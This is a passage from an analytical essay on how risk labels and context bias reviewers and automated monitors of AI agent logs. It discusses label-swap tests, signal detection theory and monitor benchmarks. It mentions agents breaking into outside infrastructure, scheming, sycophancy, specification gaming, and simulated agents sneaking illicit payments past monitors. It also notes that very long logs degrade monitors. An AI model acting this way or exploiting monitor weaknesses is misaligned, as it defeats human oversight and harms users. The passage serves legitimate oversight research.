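Using real transcripts addresses the complaint about contrived scenarios but does less to address the one about over-reading. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts using words associated with scheming, and the people who posted screenshots often added their own explanation of the system's behavior. An expectation of scheming could therefore affect both which transcripts entered the collection and how they were scored. The 698 incidents also include misaligned acts with no concealment, which the study does not count as scheming.

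People still argue over how to interpret an AI system's behavior even when nobody doubts the harm. OpenAI published reasoning from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, including the line "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport warns against picturing a being behind the text that reflects on its actions and plots against people, when the text is a language model's output in response to a program's prompts. The break-in was real under either interpretation, so a reviewer could judge the agents dangerous without deciding what, if anything, they intended.

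### Using the label only for selection and thresholds

Someone can accept all of this and still want developers to act on labels. On this intermediate view, the label should help decide which logs people read and how much suspicion is enough for a flag, but reviewers should not use it when judging a log. A developer would read nearly everything from a system that had broken into outside networks and would set a low bar for flagging its work. The reviewer would then judge each flagged log by the same standard as any other.

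The case for this view is that a label's effect on a reviewer is hard to detect or correct. A reviewer who has become more suspicious after reading a label may not notice the change, and nobody else can see how large it is. A developer can, by contrast, write down a flagging threshold, defend it and change it when it produces too many false alarms.

Thompson's model of fingerprint examination shows that lowering the threshold for reporting a match makes a reported match weaker evidence. He fitted the model to data from a large study of examiners' accuracy. At the threshold those examiners used, a reported match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation of the similarity scores cut that ratio to 39. Examiners would catch more true matches, but false matches would rise much faster.

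A lower threshold can still be worthwhile. Thompson considers a simplified court in which convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The strictest threshold he tests gives the best overall results if only 10% of suspects are guilty, and the loosest does if 90% are. In log review, missing a real problem is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so lower thresholds are easier to justify than they are in court. Thompson nevertheless doubts that examiners should adjust their thresholds case by case, since they often hear only what the police tell them, and he thinks any who do should disclose it.

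Disclosure matters just as much for flags. Suppose, using the fingerprint figures for illustration, that a developer lowers the threshold for flagging the labelled system, whose base rate of danger is 1 in 100. If a flag at that threshold multiplies the odds of danger by 39, the chance of danger is 28%. A reader who assumes the flag came from the stricter monitor, whose flags multiply the odds by 500, will put the chance at 83%. The developer has used the label openly and only once, but not knowing the threshold has still misled the reader.

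The intermediate view also leaves open who makes the final decision. If the reviewer's verdict leads straight to a shutdown, keeping the label out of that verdict means ignoring information about the base rate. Someone has to combine the reviewer's finding with the label before acting, and in a small team that may be the reviewer.

### When a reviewer needs context

The usual objection to blinding is that reviewers can't make sense of actions without knowing the circumstances. Thompson recounts a warning by the forensic scientists Keith Inman and Norah Rudin, who described laboratories running useless and even harmful tests because analysts had misunderstood the case. Log reviewers can make the same kind of mistake. For example, anyone who read Anthropic's test logs believing the environment was sealed would misinterpret them.

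Advocates of blinding reply that the reviewer should have task-relevant information, such as the user's request, the agent's permissions and the state of the network, because it affects what a harmless log would look like. A statement that the system is dangerous usually doesn't affect this, so they would withhold the system's reputation from the reviewer.

Separating relevant from irrelevant information is difficult. In *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) surveyed analysts from several forensic disciplines and found no consensus on what was relevant to their work. They concluded that disciplines need to agree on this before they can properly control what analysts see. Log review is a much newer practice, and its reviewers are unlikely to agree more readily.

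Even correct use of the Commission's rule can leave some double counting. Gebharter and Sikorski consider a contaminated DNA sample. The contamination affects what the analyst sees, so it is task-relevant and the analyst should allow for it. But if the court also hears about the contamination and treats it as a separate reason for doubt, the court discounts the evidence a second time. A court that understands how the facts are connected avoids this mistake. For other courts, Gebharter and Sikorski propose a stricter rule, under which experts use only additional information that the court lacks. This rule can force experts to ignore facts that would improve their analysis. A log reviewer could instead list the background facts behind a finding, so that whoever acts on it knows not to count them again.

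### Where the disagreement can be tested

Much of the dispute depends on how reviewers behave. Double counting is a problem only if labels change verdicts on harmless outputs. If reviewers judge an ordinary log the same way whatever they have heard about the system, there is no double counting for blinding to prevent.

If the label does change verdicts, it matters whether reviewers get better at telling dangerous logs from harmless ones. A label could help a reviewer notice a faint sign of danger that others miss, without changing verdicts on harmless logs. It could also make the reviewer more suspicious of every log, which catches more dangerous logs but raises more false alarms. A developer can get this second effect without telling reviewers anything, by lowering the threshold for flagging a log, so defenders of the label need evidence of the first.

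Alarming and reassuring labels may also differ in how strongly they affect reviewers. If "safe" or "sealed test environment" reduces a reviewer's suspicion more than "Critical" increases it, problems missed in logs that reviewers don't question are a greater danger than false alarms, the usual worry about risk labels. Hiding only the alarming labels would then leave the larger error in place.

The intermediate view depends on whether a review procedure can use the label to select logs and set thresholds without letting it influence the verdict. A reviewer who receives logs only from systems labelled dangerous will soon guess the label. Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the label might preserve an independent reading, but only if they, or whoever acts on the finding, then give the label the right weight.

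## How biased review is measured

To test whether a risk label changes verdicts, an experimenter can keep the log fixed and change only what reviewers are told about the system that produced it. Comparing reviews of two different systems cannot isolate the label's effect, because their logs also differ. If reviewers flag the labelled system more often, the cause could be its behaviour or its label.

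### The label-swap test

In a label-swap test, researchers show reviewers the same logs under different labels and compare the verdicts. Researchers have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending them matching job applications under different names.

The experimenter first removes the system's name and any other clue to its identity from the logs, then assigns the labels at random. An automated reviewer with no memory of earlier logs can read every log under every label. People remember what they have read, so each person should see each log only once, with a randomly chosen label.

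Some reviews should carry no label, to show which label changes reviewers' judgments. Suppose reviewers flag 22% of harmless logs when told the system is "Critical" and 10% when told it is "safe". If they also flag 10% with no label, the "Critical" label made them more suspicious. A no-label rate of 21% would instead mean that the "safe" label made them less suspicious, and that hiding the word "Critical" would barely change the rate. When the reviewers are language models, a neutral statement, such as the system's release date, is a useful further control because any extra sentence in their instructions can alter their answers.

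The test also needs both dangerous and harmless logs, since a label can affect them differently. Two differences summarize the result:

recall gap = P(flag | dangerous, label) − P(flag | dangerous, no label)

false positive gap = P(flag | harmless, label) − P(flag | harmless, no label)

In an invented test, an automated reviewer reads 200 dangerous logs and 1,000 harmless ones, once with an alarming label and once without.

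| | Flagged without the label | Flagged only with the label | Flagged only without it | Flagged with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous logs | 140 (70%) | 40 | 10 | 170 (85%) |
| 1,000 harmless logs | 100 (10%) | 150 | 30 | 220 (22%) |

The recall gap is 15 percentage points and the false positive gap is 12. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain gaps like these. It ignores every log whose verdict stayed the same and compares the flips in each direction:

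(flips towards a flag − flips away from a flag)² ÷ (all flips)

If the label had no overall effect, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 18 for the dangerous logs and 80 for the harmless ones, so chance is a poor explanation for either gap.

Counting only the 150 harmless logs that gained a flag would put the label's effect at 15 points instead of 12, and counting every changed verdict would put it at 18. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some verdicts would change even if the label had no effect. Running the no-label condition twice shows how many. If 30 harmless logs gain a flag between the two unlabelled runs and 30 lose one, then 60 of the 180 changed verdicts in the example look like ordinary inconsistency.

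A gap in verdicts between labels shows that the label affected the reviewer, but not that the reviewer was wrong to use it. Bayes' rule can justify some shift when the log is ambiguous, and the reviewer can't know that the experimenter assigned the label at random. Deciding whether the shift was too large requires the real base rates, which are usually missing. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking a narrower question, such as "Did the agent get round a restriction?" If the log contains everything needed to answer, the label should make no difference, and any gap is an error.

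### Counting logs, not calls

Automated reviewers are cheap to run, so an experimenter with only 40 harmless logs might have the model review each one 50 times under each label and report 2,000 pairs of verdicts. But those pairs are not independent. If one log contains an odd network request that looks sinister under the risk label, the verdict may change in all 50 of that log's pairs.

Suppose the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same log and label, and the label changes verdicts at the rates in the harmless row above. The false positive gap is then 12 points. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Treating the 40 logs as the sample gives a margin of about 13 points, so the range includes zero. The extra calls measure very precisely how this model treats these 40 logs, but they give no information about how it would treat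 others.

Evaluators should average the repeated reviews of each log under each label, take the difference between labels, and calculate the uncertainty from how much that difference varies across logs. Logs that share a template or a user request should count as one group, since they may share a feature that triggers the reviewer. Testing several wordings of the label is also useful, because a result for "Critical in cybersecurity" may not hold for "involved in three past break-ins".

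### Discrimination and threshold

In the invented test, the label led the reviewer to catch more dangerous logs but also to raise more false alarms. The reviewer might have become better at telling dangerous logs from safe ones, or just more willing to flag any log. Signal detection theory, which was developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes between these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each log produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags every log above a certain bar. Harmless logs produce a bell curve of suspicion levels, and dangerous logs produce a second bell curve of the same width, centered higher up. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centers in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the recall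 and the false positive rate:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer does no better than guessing. A lower c means the reviewer flags more readily.

Without the label, the reviewer's recall was 70% and the false positive rate was 10%:

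d′ = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8

c = −½ × (0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38

With the label, recall was 85% and the false positive rate about 22%:

d′ = 1.04 − (−0.77) = 1.8

c = −½ × (1.04 − 0.77) = −0.13

The reviewer was no better at telling dangerous logs from harmless ones. The label only lowered the bar, by about half a standard deviation.

If ordinary traffic contained 100 dangerous logs among 100,000, that shift would raise the number of dangerous logs the reviewer catches from 70 to 85, but it would also raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 22,000. Each of the 15 additional catches would come with about 800 additional false alarms, and precision would fall from 0.7% to 0.4%. The shift would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 800 times as harmful as a false alarm.

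The next table compares this result with two others that a label could produce.

| Effect of the label | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Lowers the threshold | 85% | 22% | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Improves discrimination | 78% | 6% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Worsens discrimination | 60% | 15% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The result in the third row would favor showing reviewers the label. The result in the last row is also possible, because a label can draw attention to the wrong part of a log. For example, a reviewer looking for hacking may study a harmless network request and overlook a deleted backup.

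These formulas assume two equally wide bell curves. If the real curves have different shapes, lowering the bar can change d′ even when the reviewer's ability to tell dangerous logs from harmless ones stays the same. If the reviewer gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the experimenter can calculate how often a randomly chosen dangerous log scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is a better check because it doesn't depend on where anyone sets the bar. A d′ of 1.8 corresponds to the dangerous log scoring higher in about 90% of such pairs.

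### A test set with paired logs

A label-swap test needs dangerous and harmless logs that resemble each other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,010 examples for testing automated reviewers, arranged in 1,505 pairs. Each pair has the same request with two different answers, one that shows misbehavior and one that doesn't, so a reviewer cannot score well just by flagging certain topics.

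The pairs cover three kinds of misbehavior: safety violations, sycophancy, and specification gaming. Safety violations include code with a security hole, paired with a secure version that does the same job. For sycophancy, Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which the same model answered correctly without a hint and switched to a wrong answer when someone hinted at it. In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in how people will judge its work.

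Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as reviewers and published detailed rates for four of them under three sets of instructions. Overall false positive rates ranged from 29% to 58%, and the reviewers missed between 7% and 36% of the misbehavior. The study mostly used inexpensive models, so these rates are a poor guide to how the best current monitors perform. The harmless answers are also harder to judge than most ordinary traffic, since many respond to requests designed to elicit misbehavior.

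The benchmark shows how much the wording of a reviewer's instructions can matter, though it does not test risk labels. When Yang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its recall rose from 85% to 93% and its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. By the formulas above, d′ went from 1.4 to 1.3 while c fell from −0.3 to −0.8, so the request made the model more likely to flag but no better at telling which cases to flag. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting "mainly shifts the operating point". The exception among their four models was Qwen3-14B, which missed less and raised slightly fewer false alarms when given the same request. Its d′ rose from 0.8 to 1.2. A risk label could conceivably improve some reviewers' d′ too, so an experimenter should calculate it for each reviewer separately.

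Another result shows why a test should include harmless logs. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of sycophancy, then tested how well it detected specification gaming in code. Its recall rose from 51% to 93%, which would have looked like a great improvement in a test that included only misbehavior. But the share of harmless answers it flagged also rose, from 35% to 89%. Its d′ was close to zero before and after training.

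An experimenter could turn this set into a label-swap test by adding a risk label to the instructions. The existing instructions would need to change first, because they tell the reviewer that it is auditing the work of "a student", and that description of the author might make errors look innocent.

### Incident records and uneven review

Developers already have incident records, so using them costs less than running experiments, but a label may have affected which incidents were recorded. If a developer reads more of a system's logs because the system is labeled risky, the extra incidents they find can make the label look correct when it has no basis.

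Suppose two models each produce a million logs, of which 1,000 are dangerous. One model has a risk label, so the developer reads a random 20% of its logs and only 1% of the other model's. Reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous logs they read, so they find 140 of the 200 in the labelled model's sample and 7 of the 10 in the unlabelled model's. The labelled model now has 20 times as many recorded incidents, which seems to confirm the label, although both models produce dangerous logs at the same rate.

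Dividing by the number of logs read corrects the comparison. Seven incidents in 10,000 logs and 140 in 200,000 are both a rate of 0.07%. The correction works only if the developer chose the logs at random and reviewed both sets equally strictly. If the label also lowered the reviewers' threshold, as in the earlier example, they would find 170 incidents in the labelled model's sample, and its corrected rate would still look about a fifth higher than the other model's. A developer who counted unconfirmed flags as incidents would get rates of about 22% for the labelled model and 10% for the other.

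The error can grow if the developer uses the record to decide what to read next. Researchers have studied this problem in predictive policing, in which police use software to analyze crime records and decide where to send officers. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

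Lum and Isaac ran the police records through PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. They assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data for later predictions. Over a simulated year, predicted crime in the targeted areas rose further above predicted crime elsewhere. HRDAG, in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, points out that this feedback loop can start even with unbiased data, because representative records become unrepresentative once the program directs the patrols.

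Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how such a loop behaves in a simple model. One officer covers two areas. A jar holds red balls for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for crimes recorded in the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that color.

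If the crime rate is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer's visits eventually go almost entirely to the second area. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each color were in the jar at the start. For log review, the starting balls correspond to a system's existing record. If one system starts with three recorded incidents and an equally dangerous system starts with one, the first will keep receiving three quarters of the review on average, because the developer never collects the evidence that would show the two are equally dangerous.

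This proof applies to log review only if a developer can read a limited amount and divides that reading according to past incidents. A developer who already reads nearly everything from a system, as OpenAI does with Astra's tool-using work, can't read much more of it. The loop could still affect how that developer divides its attention among its other models, or how it orders a search of old logs.

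Ensign and colleagues also worked out a remedy. If the officer visits an area 90% of the time, the program should discard 90% of the crimes the officer discovers there, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. Giving each incident less weight the more often the officer visits has the same effect. In log review, so does dividing the number of problems found by the number of logs read. In simulations with Oakland data, the uncorrected model sent every patrol to the busier of two areas, although the true crime rates justified sending only about 57% there. The corrected model settled near that share.

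Residents notice crimes whether or not an officer is there, so their reports reduced the distortion, but didn't remove it. Complaints from users and affected organizations could similarly reduce distortion in log review. They would help less if the label were public, since people who had heard that a system was dangerous might report more of what it did. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate, and they acknowledge that their corrections may fail if the reports don't.

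### Hit rates

Another way to look for bias in existing records is to compare hit rates. Economists who study police searches compare the share of searched drivers in each group who were carrying something illegal. If officers search one group on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those searches should find something. In log review, the hit rate is the share of flags that investigators confirm, also called precision. If investigators confirm 5% of the flags on a labelled system and 15% on an unlabelled one, reviewers may be flagging the labelled system on weaker evidence.

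This test can fail when the two systems have different mixtures of logs. Suppose reviewers flag the unlabelled system's logs if they have more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the labelled system's if they have more than a 2% chance. The reviewers are therefore stricter with the labelled system. Each system receives 1,000 flags:

- Every flagged log from the unlabelled system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Investigators confirm about 100 flags, a hit rate of 10%.
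- From the labelled system, 800 flagged logs have a 3% chance of being dangerous and 200 have a 60% chance. Investigators confirm about 24 of the former and 120 of the latter, a hit rate of about 14%.

Reviewers were harsher on the labelled system, but the test makes them look more lenient because that system has the higher hit rate. The 200 obvious cases raised the average and hid the 800 weak ones. A hit rate covers all the flagged logs, while bias in the threshold affects only the logs near it. Comparing the logs that reviewers only just decided to flag would be fairer, but most records don't show which ones those were.

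Hit rates also depend on who confirms the flags. If investigators know the label and it influences them too, they will confirm more of the weak cases, and the labelled system's hit rate will rise.

### Flags on Wikipedia edits

When an automated reviewer scores each item and flags everything above a fixed cutoff, researchers can study the items near that cutoff. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) did this with edits to 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A program called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. Volunteers who had switched on a set of filters saw colored flags beside edits whose scores passed cutoffs such as "maybe damaging" and "likely damaging".

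An edit scored just above a cutoff for flagging should be almost the same quality as one scored just below it. If volunteers undo many more of the edits just above the cutoff, the flag is probably the reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, approximates a randomized experiment using ordinary records. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used only edits with scores within 0.03 of a cutoff.

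The flags made volunteers much more likely to undo an edit. On English Wikipedia, volunteers undid about 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" cutoff and about 17% just above it. At the "likely damaging" cutoff, the share rose from about 25% to about 47%.

Flags might have caused these increases by leading volunteers to open edits they would otherwise never have read, or by making them judge edits more harshly once they had opened them. The records don't show which edits volunteers read and left alone, so the study cannot separate attention from judgement, a distinction on which the intermediate view of risk labels depends.

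TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person restored an edit that somebody had undone, and treated this as an indirect sign that the original decision was unfair, much like a false positive. Among editors without an account, the share of undone edits that a third person restored fell slightly at the "likely damaging" cutoff, from 3.1% to 2.8%. If flags had led volunteers to undo many good edits, the share should have risen. The evidence is limited, since few people recheck such decisions and those who do may also have seen the flag.

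Wikipedia's nearest equivalent to a risk label is the editor's status. Volunteers can see whether an editor has an account, and editors without one have a reputation for vandalism. Just below the "maybe damaging" cutoff, volunteers undid about 14% of edits by people without accounts and 5% of edits by people with them. Just above it, where edits are flagged, the figures were 19% and 14%. The flag therefore increased suspicion more for account holders, whom volunteers had suspected less, and the gap between the groups narrowed. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that the flag widened the gap between account holders with and without a profile page.

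These comparisons cannot show that the author's status caused the original difference, because nobody assigned accounts at random and edits with similar scores could still differ in ways ORES didn't measure. Wikipedia's flags also differ from risk labels in that they describe a particular edit rather than a whole system.

A developer whose automated reviewer scores logs could apply the same method to its own flags. It would need to record which logs people opened and what they decided, and to get reliable verdicts on logs just below the cutoff, which people rarely read.

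### Deciding which logs were dangerous

Calculating recall, false positive rates or hit rates requires knowing which logs were really dangerous. Sometimes an investigator can tell from the outcome, by checking whether money reached the wrong account or whether a malicious package ran. An agent's intentions are much harder to establish. If an agent writes code with a security hole and its reasoning doesn't mention the hole, the log may look the same whether the agent planted the hole or made a mistake.

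Experimenters usually ask people to decide such cases, and those people may have the same bias as the reviewers under test. In the invented label-swap test, the label led the reviewer to flag 150 harmless logs that it would otherwise have passed. If the people preparing the answer key also knew the label and wrongly marked 120 of those logs as dangerous, the key would contain 320 dangerous logs and 880 harmless ones. Measured against that key, the reviewer's recall would be 44% without the label and 91% with it, while its false positive rate would be 11% in both cases. Its d′ would appear to rise from about 1.1 to 2.5. A lower threshold would look like a large improvement in discrimination because the reviewer and the answer key shared the same error.

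Hiding the label from the people who prepare the answer key prevents this error. When volunteers labelled edits to train ORES, Wikipedia's interface hid information about each edit's author. In log review, annotators would also need to avoid using a system's style or tasks to guess which system it is.

Experimenters can also create logs whose status they already know, by inserting an unauthorized payment into a harmless log or instructing an agent to carry out a hidden task. AutoMonitor-Bench's specification-gaming cases come from requests with loopholes that its designers planted, and two annotators had to agree on a case before it was included. Yang and colleagues still describe the lack of fully verifiable answers as a central problem for testing monitors. Requiring agreement also removes ambiguous cases, where a label can influence the verdict most. A label-swap test that uses only clear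 cases could therefore underestimate the label's effect on reviewers in practice.

An experimenter can count how many verdicts change with the label, and in which direction, without knowing which logs were dangerous. The experimenter needs that information only to determine whether the changes made the reviewer more accurate.

### Long logs

The length of a log can affect a reviewer's suspicion even when nothing in the log is wrong. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated bank transfers. An agent had to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed her friends and pay them. In the malicious versions, it also did something wrong, such as sending money to an address with one letter changed or splitting a prohibited payment into smaller ones. In the harmless versions, the experimenters removed or reversed the malicious action.

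The researchers produced logs of different lengths, many of them padded with irrelevant email and file searches. The longest had more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Seven Claude models then scored each log for suspicion from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score for malicious logs minus the average for harmless ones.

With short logs, the models scored the malicious versions higher. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could score harmless logs higher than malicious ones, and beyond 50,000 the gap was close to zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overload, where a model that can't keep track of what happened in a long log defaults to rating the log as suspicious.

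Besides lengthening the logs, the added material gave the longest ones a very different mix of tool use from the originals in three of the four kinds of test, which could have looked strange in itself. The split-payment logs kept nearly the same mix at every length, and the gap still collapsed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the mix isn't the whole explanation. However, some models refused to score the split-payment logs, apparently mistaking the task for a request to help with money laundering.

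The suspicion gap also doesn't capture every effect of a label. If a label raised every score by one point, the gap would stay the same, but many more harmless logs would cross the flagging threshold. A label-swap test that uses scores should therefore report the average score for harmless logs separately.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing the work between two models. One read the full log and listed the relevant facts in neutral terms, and the other scored only that list. For most kinds of violation, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points in the longest logs. But in some split-payment cases, the neutral list made the wrongdoing less obvious, and the second model scored it lower.

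Log length can easily distort a comparison between labelled and unlabelled systems. Developers tend to give longer tasks to more capable agents, which are also the ones that receive capability labels, so if reviewers flag labelled systems more often, the longer logs may be the reason. A label-swap test avoids this problem because each log has the same length under every label. The dangerous and harmless logs should still be similar in length, because otherwise a reviewer who is suspicious of long logs could appear to be good at detecting danger. Labels can't be swapped in deployed records, so the developer should compare logs of similar length and task before attributing any difference to the label.

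## What risk cues do to automated reviewers

A brief search found no label-swap test of automated reviewers that used a risk designation such as "Critical in cybersecurity". Researchers have instead varied details such as the name of the model that wrote an answer, the experience of the programmer who wrote some code, the result of an earlier check, and whether the reviewer produced the work itself.

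Most of these cues concern competence or quality, not danger. Some also describe the item under review, whereas a risk label describes the system that produced it. "This code failed a security check" is evidence about that code, and a reviewer could reasonably give it more weight than a statement about its author's capabilities. The experiments show how easily a sentence of background can sway a language model, but they give only a rough idea of how the word "Critical" would affect one.

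### Naming the model

Reviewers can infer a model's risk designation from its name, so experiments that reveal names are fairly relevant here. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, once without names and once with the name of the model that wrote each answer. Without names, the reviewers favored their own answers by 1.240 on the study's measure of bias. Revealing the names reduced that figure by 0.094, or about 8%. The reviewers were probably responding to style, formatting or habits of reasoning, which they could recognize without a name. If the same is true of logs, deleting the word "Astra" may not be enough to blind an automated reviewer. But the experiment measured favoritism towards a reviewer's own work and did not test suspicion of a model with a dangerous reputation.

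False names had larger effects in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated one another's writing. One score for Claude's work fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% when it was labeled "Gemini". Gemini gave ChatGPT's work 60.7% when it was labeled "Claude", the highest single score in that round. Names can therefore carry reputations, but the reputations here were for writing quality. A name that lowers a model's marks for prose might not make its network requests look suspicious.

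### Cues about code

The largest relevant experiment is about security flaws. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight language models whether pieces of C and C++ code were safe or vulnerable. The test set contained 435 functions (small, self-contained parts of a program) with a known flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. The researchers kept the code fixed and changed only a sentence or two of the instructions. They used three kinds of cue, each with a reassuring and an alarming version:

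- **Author.** The code came from a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of flaw hunters, or from a newly hired junior developer.
- **Framing.** The instructions pointed out either that recognizing safe code prevents unnecessary delays or that missing a flaw can lead to a serious breach.
- **Earlier verdict.** An automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

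The table gives the change in the false positive rate, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced the reassuring version of each cue with the alarming one.

| Reviewer | Author | Framing | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | +13 | +31 | +9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 | +37 | +45 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16 | +23 | +20 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +23 | +30 | +24 |
| Mistral 3 | +25 | +27 | −14 |
| GPT 5.2 | −6 | +22 | −11 |
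| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | +19 | +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3 | +21 | +5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged 51% of the harmless functions when the instructions said "SAFE" and 84% when they said "VULNERABLE". GPT 5.2's rate fell from 89% to 78%. Shahriar and colleagues could not explain these reversals. Mistral 3 reversed only with some wordings. Its false positive rate fell by 14 points when the earlier verdict changed from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE", but rose by 22 points when the instructions said the code "did not pass" its security checks instead of "passed". This is a good reason to test a risk label in several wordings.

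The author cue most resembles a label on a system, because it describes the source of the code rather than the code. It affected the five open models about six times as strongly as the three commercial ones, relative to how many flaws each model normally found. A second version of the cue, unrelated to security, described the author as either a long-time contributor known for making software run faster or a newcomer whose earlier contribution had been rejected as inefficient. Switching from the contributor to the newcomer raised LLaMA 3.3's false positive rate by 45 points. If risk labels can also affect judgments about unrelated matters, a "High" rating in biology might make a reviewer more suspicious of a log about deleted files.

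The author cue may have affected the commercial models even though its average effect on them was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 of the flawed functions only when the supposed author was the junior developer, and another 15 only when it was the security engineer. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that nearly cancel out. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain some of the differences, since the models' answers included a little randomness and Claude's average response to the author cues could not be distinguished from zero in repeated runs on a smaller set.

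The author cue affected detection more when flaws were harder to recognize. It shifted detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require the reviewer to follow values through the function, such as a possible division by zero, and by about 9 points for flaws that often have an obvious pattern, such as freeing the same piece of memory twice. Ambiguous logs probably resemble the harder flaws.

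The experiment is good evidence that background about an author can change security verdicts, but its figures are not estimates of how a risk label would affect a current log monitor. A junior developer may seem careless, which is a different concern from a system's ability to break into well-protected networks. The models also read single functions rather than long records of an agent's work, and OpenAI has released several models since GPT 5.2.

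### More flags, but no better detection

The alarming cues usually led reviewers to catch more flaws, but also to raise more false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in the false positive rate against the change in recall across 48 combinations of model and cue, and found a slope of 0.994. For each additional percentage point of flawed functions they flagged, reviewers also flagged about one additional point of harmless ones. Precision stayed between 49% and 55% with the author and earlier-verdict cues. The researchers compare the effect to a volume knob that controls how readily a model calls code vulnerable.

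These reviewers were very poor at the task even without risk cues. Half of the functions were flawed, so flagging at random would have given a precision of 50%. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% of the flawed functions and 63% of the harmless ones, a d′ of only about 0.3. LLaMA 4 flagged about 91% of each. A reviewer that cannot tell two groups apart flags about the same share of both, however readily it flags, so the two rates rise and fall together. The slope of 0.994 therefore shows that the cues did not turn weak reviewers into good ones, but it leaves open how a label would affect a monitor that was already good.

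In a better monitor, the same shift could have quite different results depending on where the threshold starts. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 3 and a label lowers its threshold by half a standard deviation. If it started with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 7%, these would rise to about 98% and 16%, so the false positive rate would rise about twice as much as recall. If it started with a much stricter threshold, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, these would rise to about 69% and 0.6%. The label helps the first monitor little, but it lets the second catch many more dangerous logs while adding only half a point to the false positive rate. On ordinary traffic, even that half point could mean a lot of wasted work.

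The reviewers' explanations provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the slope. GPT 5.2 passed nine flawed functions both with neutral instructions and with the junior developer as author, but flagged them when the author was the security engineer. Shahriar and colleagues checked whether it had found the actual flaws. Its explanations were right in two cases, partly right in two, and clearly wrong in five. Counting only correct verdicts would have attributed nine new detections to the cue. The sample is small and comes from one model, which was limited to ten words per explanation, but it suggests that some of the apparent gains in recall came from lucky verdicts.

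One could object that the reviewers used the background sensibly, since a function that has failed a security check is more likely to be flawed and a careful reader might look at it again. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at harmless code would find no flaw, so false positives should not have risen. That is a good answer if the cue should only prompt a closer look. But under Bayes' rule, a reviewer who is still unsure after reading the code can also use the failed check to decide, which would raise both rates. Whether the shifts were too large depends on how often such checks are right, which the instructions didn't say. The invented flaws are better evidence of bias, because no earlier verdict can justify reporting a problem that isn't in the code.

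All eight models called more code vulnerable with the alarming frame than with the reassuring one. Responding to the framing cue in this way is harder to defend, because the researchers asked the models to decide whether the code was vulnerable. The harm a missed flaw could do can justify flagging code for a closer look, but it isn't evidence that the code has a flaw.

### Scores from an earlier reviewer

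Automated reviewers often work in a chain, and a later one may see the score that an earlier one gave. The influence of an earlier score or verdict on a later judgement is called anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score has this influence even when it contains no information.

Eight language models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was good enough to accept. The texts were competent but not outstanding answers to tasks in code review, creative writing, factual questions and summarization. In one condition, the models saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In another, the instructions also described the answer as a revision, gave an attempt number and included a "prior score". The researchers had drawn that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

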